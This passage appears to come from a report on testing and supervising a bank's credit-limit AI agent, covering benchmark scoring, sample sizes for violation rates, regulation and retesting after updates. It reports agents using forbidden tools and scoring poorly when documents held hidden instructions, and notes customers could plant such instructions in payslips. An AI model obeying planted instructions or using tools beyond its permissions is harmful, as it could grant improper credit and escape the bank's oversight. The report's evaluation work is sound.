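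The overall score multiplies boundary compliance by a weighted average of the rest:

score = compliance × (0.70 × completion + 0.15 × action validity + 0.15 × stability)

If the credit-limit agent twice uses a forbidden tool that opens investment accounts but does everything else perfectly, its data access score falls to 0.40. The average of its three compliance scores (tools, data and information) is then 0.80, and so is its overall score. A bank that applied minimum scores would still fail the agent.

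The penalty is smaller still if the agent opens the wrong customer's file with a tool it is allowed to use. Under the paper's detailed rules, this affects only the action validity score, where the criterion for correct records makes up a fifth of the mark, or 3% of the overall score before the compliance multiplier (0.20 × 0.15). The rule also weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the low scores for data access, that agents mostly choose reasonable tools and apply them to the wrong records. Those scores count the use of forbidden or unnecessary tools that open records, which is a different mistake.

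Hidden instructions were the most consistent weakness. All ten pairs scored between 0.17 and 0.24 when a document or tool result contained hidden instructions, compared with 0.33 to 0.68 when tools failed. GPT-5.4 judged these tests and was also one of the models tested, so the exact values are uncertain. The weakness still matters for credit decisions because customers could hide instructions in the payslips and bank statements they supply for the agent to read.

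The other results probably overstate the risk for an agent that works alone. Single agents scored 0.91 for tool use and 0.85 for data access, while teams of agents scored 0.64 and 0.63. HarnessAudit also checks its rules only after the run, so it doesn't block forbidden calls, which a bank's harness could do.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

The floor for prohibited actions is zero, but a clean test does not prove that the true rate is zero. If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the bank needs enough cases that an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

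0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The bank therefore needs 299 cases without a violation. If it decides in advance to tolerate one violation, it needs 473.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no violation | Cases needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An agent has a good chance of passing only if its true violation rate is well below the claimed rate. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% gets through 299 cases without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

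Showing that the violation rate is below 1% may also not be enough. If the bank handles 20,000 requests a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 200 violations. Proving a much lower rate by running the agent soon becomes impractical, which is another reason to enforce the most important rules in software. The bank can then test the code directly, for example to show that the limit tool rejects an increase of €1,001 without approval.

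The calculation holds only if the cases are a random sample of the requests that the agent will receive. The specially written cases in the bank's test plan are useful for finding faults, but they should not count towards the 299. The agent must also stay the same throughout the test. According to *READY or Not* (2026), which describes a method for qualifying agents in companies, a bank that changes its agent after seeing the results needs a set of cases that it has not used before. The change may have fixed only the failures that the bank saw.

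### Why repeating a few cases is not enough

Suppose the bank has only 23 cases and runs each 13 times. That also makes 299 runs, but provides much less information. If the agent misreads the rule on self-employed income and none of the 23 customers is self-employed, no number of repeats will reveal the mistake.

Statisticians describe the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case ends the same way. With m runs of each case, the effective number of independent runs is

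effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) estimated ρ by running most of its agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, it found values from about 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model. With these values, the bank's 299 runs would provide only as much information as 65 or 29 independent runs, respectively. If the bank found no violations, it could then claim only that the violation rate is below about 4.5% or 10%. This is a rough guide, since the GAIA figures describe correct answers and rule violations may be more or less repetitive. The bank could not estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because the results would not vary.

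*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on editing program files that ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. The divisor in the formula ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure. At the upper end, 13 runs of a task gave little more information than one. The paper concludes that adding tasks, rather than repeats, would have made its tests more sensitive.

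*READY or Not* therefore counts all runs of one case as a single unit. It also keeps related cases together in the analysis, such as several requests from the same customer. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, so the bank could run 299 different cases once each to estimate the rate of violations, then repeat a few dozen of them to see whether the agent decides the same way each time.

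### What supervisors require

In April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also announced a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

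Because of this exclusion, the guidance covers only part of the credit-limit system. A statistical model that predicts whether the customer will repay fits the guidance's definition of a model. The guidance excludes the agent that reads the prediction and decides on the increase. It also excludes a rule that caps increases at €1,000, because the definition leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. A bank could follow the guidance closely without ever testing how these parts work together.

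Banks still need controls on their agents despite the exclusion. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) advises them to rely on their broader risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. KPMG (2026) points out that supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Hsu and colleagues see a gap in supervisors' expectations and intend the Profile to start filling it.

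The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its principles for model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. According to Huyut, the statement covers AI only as part of banks' use of models generally. A UK bank therefore has to consider whether the statement applies to the whole agent or only to the scoring model the agent uses.

The EU's AI Act has more specific rules, but the ones that matter most here do not apply yet. The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would very probably include an agent that decides credit limits for individuals. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee them, including by overriding a decision or stopping the system. A bank using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

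These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the rules for this group of high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay covers providers of these systems and the firms that use them (Data Protection Report, 2026). The duty to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems already applies.

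The Act requires human oversight but leaves much of it unspecified, and Hsu and colleagues object that it includes no scale of autonomy. A bank could assign an officer to approve every increase, and the officer could approve them all without reading them. The approval log and the planted errors would show whether the officer was actually reviewing the increases.

### Validating the pair after every update

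Huyut concludes from the simulated bank that banks should validate the model and harness together instead of the model alone. HarnessAudit supports this, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for compliance in one harness and 0.34 in another. Coding agents show a similar pattern in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), where upgrading the model helped more than twice as much in one harness as in the others, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model. Testing more cases in the old harness would not show how the model performs in a new one, because more data helps only if it addresses the right source of uncertainty (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026).

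The main objection is cost. Hsu and colleagues' two example Profiles are valid for one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. Coding harnesses can change several times a week, so a bank that followed every release would rarely have a valid Profile. The regressions in Claude Code also show that the bank cannot assume a small update is harmless.

The cost of retesting depends on what the bank wants to detect. At $0.41 per unchecked run, the figure from Jain's experiment, 299 runs would cost about $120. Detecting small changes in quality costs much more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's overall score varied between reruns with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the usual sample-size formula shows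 that detecting a 2-point change four times out of five takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per version, and detecting a 1-point change takes about 36. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so even the 2-point test takes about 4,500 attempts per version.

Staff time is likely to cost more than the model, because someone has to establish the correct decision for each test case and read the records of the failures. The bank can reuse its test cases after a vendor's update, since the vendor has never seen them and so cannot have tuned the harness to pass them. Once the bank changes the agent in response to the results, it needs new cases.

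Not every update requires the full test. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a Profile, changes that require partial retesting and changes that have no effect on the claim, but they do not specify which changes belong in each category. For the credit-limit agent, one reasonable division would be to run scripted tests of the controls, like Joshi's, after every release, and to also run the 299 cases after a change to the model, its instructions or how the harness manages context. A new group of customers or a new type of action would require a new Profile.

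They also propose a separate Profile for platforms on which a bank's staff build many agents. The bank would test the platform's limits once, and every agent on it would rely on the result. This saves work, but a fault in the platform would void the Profiles of all its agents at once.

A bank that stays on one version to reduce retesting misses security fixes. When an urgent fix arrives, the bank can install it and move the agent from T3 to T2 until the tests are complete. Credit officers would then approve every increase, including those below €1,000.
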